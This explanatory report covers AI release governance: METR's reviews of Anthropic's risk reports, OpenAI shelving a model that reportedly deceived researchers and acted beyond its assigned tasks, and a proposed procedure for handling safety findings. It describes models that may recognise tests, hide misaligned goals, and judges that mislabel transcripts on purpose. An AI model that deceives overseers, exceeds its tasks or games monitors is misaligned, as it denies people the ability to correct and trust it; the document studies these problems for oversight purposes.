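METR, an outside organization that tests AI models' capabilities, concludes in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic relied too heavily on the survey. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so someone who put the chance at 1 percent and someone who put it at 45 percent would have given the same answer. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that it would help decide the threshold, and the key question appeared under a heading about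 capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR's own experiments had also made it doubt that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work.

METR considered the follow-up a smaller problem, and the summaries it saw showed no sign of strong pressure on staff. But Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers pointed toward danger. If it had also questioned the other eleven, some of them might have changed their answers in the other direction. One of the five also never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no, and expected the company to correct it.

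Even so, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. So the experts' conclusion was probably right, but their stated evidence did not establish it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also questions whether the tests of Opus 4.6's conduct were sensitive enough to detect misbehaviour. The model may have recognized some of them as tests, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that they had missed. METR was unsure whether to accept Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. It still agreed that the overall risk of sabotage was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already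 been in public use for several weeks without a major incident.

In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The new report also covered more capable models, so the change does not prove the February rating wrong. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, says the rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with less conviction because the best task-based tests had stopped being informative. February's summary table, however, had put that rating at "very low". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

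### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model had ignored instructions in internal testing, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a New York Times report that also attributed the decision to safety standards.

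It is unclear from these accounts which findings came from automated tests. "Internal testing" could mean an AI judge's score, a researcher reading transcripts, or staff who noticed the behaviour while using the model. The accounts also attribute the decision to the company without naming the person who made it. The case therefore shows that a developer will sometimes give up a planned release over alignment findings, but it does not show that an AI reviewer prevailed over a senior expert.

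The decision went against OpenAI's commercial interest, which suggests the people who made it took the findings seriously. But the delay may have cost OpenAI less than it seems, because it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. A company with no recent product to sell would find the same decision harder.

### Where the comparison with clinics and code fails

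A hospital can usually learn eventually whether a patient had cancer, but nobody will learn what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done in public use. When a company does release a model, months without an incident are good evidence against a fault that would appear every day, but weak evidence against one that appears only in rare circumstances or against sabotage that nobody notices.

Unlike a tumour or a software bug, a model might also change its behaviour when it is examined. A second test of the same kind can therefore repeat the first one's mistake, however carefully people run it.

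An AI judge may come from the same developer as the model it reviews and have learned from similar data, whereas a medical AI and a doctor learn in different ways. The *SciIntBench* figures suggest that even judges from different companies share many of the same disagreements with human verdicts. A judge could also mislabel a transcript deliberately. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe experimental simulations in which models did this to influence what happened later. The simulations don't show how often a judge would do this in normal use, but they are a reason to have people check some of its verdicts.

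The experts also have more at stake than a radiologist, who gains little by dismissing one finding. A developer's staff may have spent months on the model whose release depends on their answer. Outside reviewers may not be fully independent either. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review of automated research. The review appeared without redactions, but METR wants to end such vetoes.

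Some earlier lessons still apply. A finding can be real but overrated, and an expert who rejects it should name a fact that someone else can check. Recording each side's view before they discuss it works for transcripts as well as for scans. The main thing missing is a record of accuracy based on real outcomes, and seniority can't replace it.

AI developers have one advantage over hospitals. They can run the same model through the same situation a thousand times and test it again a year later with better tools, which doctors can't do with a patient.

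### A procedure drawn from other fields

The following procedure is an inference from medicine, software and aviation. It does not rest on any trial with AI safety findings.

1. Try to reproduce the finding, with the number of attempts fixed in advance.
2. Establish what happened before rating how serious it is.
3. Hold the release, or wider use inside the company, for a limited time.
4. Give the case to a reviewer outside the team that wants to release the model.
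5. Require written reasons from anyone who overrides the finding.
6. Audit a sample of the decisions later.

The number of runs matters because models don't behave the same way every time. If a model deceives the user in 1 percent of runs, there is an 82 percent chance that 20 further runs will show no deception. It takes about 300 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Some of the runs should use a more realistic setting, in case the behaviour was a response to an artificial test. For a capability finding, the team should also try better tools. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with a new software setup, more than double its speedup with the standard one.

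To establish what happened, a reviewer should start with the log of actions and, where possible, a simple rule like Im's. The log records whether a model deleted a file, even when the model's polite explanation misleads a judge. The reviewer should then rate severity on a written scale. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) had AI judges rule twice on the same 378 actions in a simulated crisis exercise. When a judge could only adjust a rulebook's answer, 3 to 6 percent of outcomes changed on the second ruling, compared with 14 to 16 percent when it could decide freely. Epstein measured consistency, not accuracy, but a severity rating that changes on a second reading is a poor basis for stopping a release.

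Either the AI reviewer or a member of staff could start the hold, as in the either-can-stop rule. The hold should apply only to findings that would be grave if true, and last perhaps ten working days. If nobody can reproduce the finding by then and the outside reviewer sees no other reason for concern, the hold ends. If the finding is confirmed, the release waits until a named executive accepts or overrides it in writing. The deadline then puts pressure on the executive to decide. The hold must also cover internal use, because Anthropic, for example, uses its frontier models internally before releasing them.

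A reviewer outside the release team needs the raw transcripts and test settings, because the team's summary would leave out whatever the team had overlooked. In most cases, the reviewer can be an internal team that reports to someone else. In the most serious cases, the reviewer should come from another organization and be free to publish a dissent, from which the company can remove only sensitive details.

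A good reason to override an AI reviewer is that it lacked something specific, such as part of a record. "The scenario was unrealistic" is acceptable only if someone has run a realistic version and the behaviour disappeared. When the reason is staff opinion, as with Opus 4.6, the company should let people give any probability from 0 to 100 percent and ask everyone the same follow-up questions.

The later audit should sample overrides, accepted findings, and cases that nobody flagged. Since outcomes will often be missing, the auditor can run newer tests on old models and compare past decisions with known incidents. Faults can stay hidden for a long time. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse.

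### Alarms, delays and trust in AI judges

Whether AI judges bury a developer's staff in alarms, as drug alerts did in hospitals, depends on where the company applies the procedure. Suppose it runs each of Petri's 170 seeds ten times before a release, and the judge wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless transcripts, about the rate for Im's main judge. That would produce roughly 50 false alarms, which one person could read in a week. The same error rate across a million ordinary conversations would produce 30,000. Findings from everyday use should therefore go into a queue that people sample and sort, and only a grave finding that someone has reproduced should trigger a hold. Software vulnerability reports already have a backlog because they arrive faster than people can verify them.

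Delaying a release does harm, including to safety. People keep using the old model in the meantime, and it may have faults that the new one fixes. By the threshold given earlier, a finding with a 5 percent chance of being real justifies a hold if missing the problem would do more than 20 times as much harm as the hold, assuming the hold would catch the problem. But nobody can reliably estimate the harm from a catastrophe, and a large enough guess would justify stopping every release forever. Trying to reproduce the finding limits how far this argument can go. After ten days of failed attempts, the 5 percent estimate should have fallen, and anyone who wants a longer hold should have to explain why it hasn't.

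Staff may still come to trust AI judges too much, as many of the doctors in the experiments did. The procedure lets an AI's finding start a hold but never lets an AI's approval end one. This limits the harm from false reassurance during a dispute, but it doesn't address misbehaviour that the judge never flags. A developer can estimate how much a judge misses by planting transcripts of known misbehaviour among the routine ones and counting how many the judge catches. The planted cases should include agents that break a rule while remaining polite, since Im's main judge almost always passed those.
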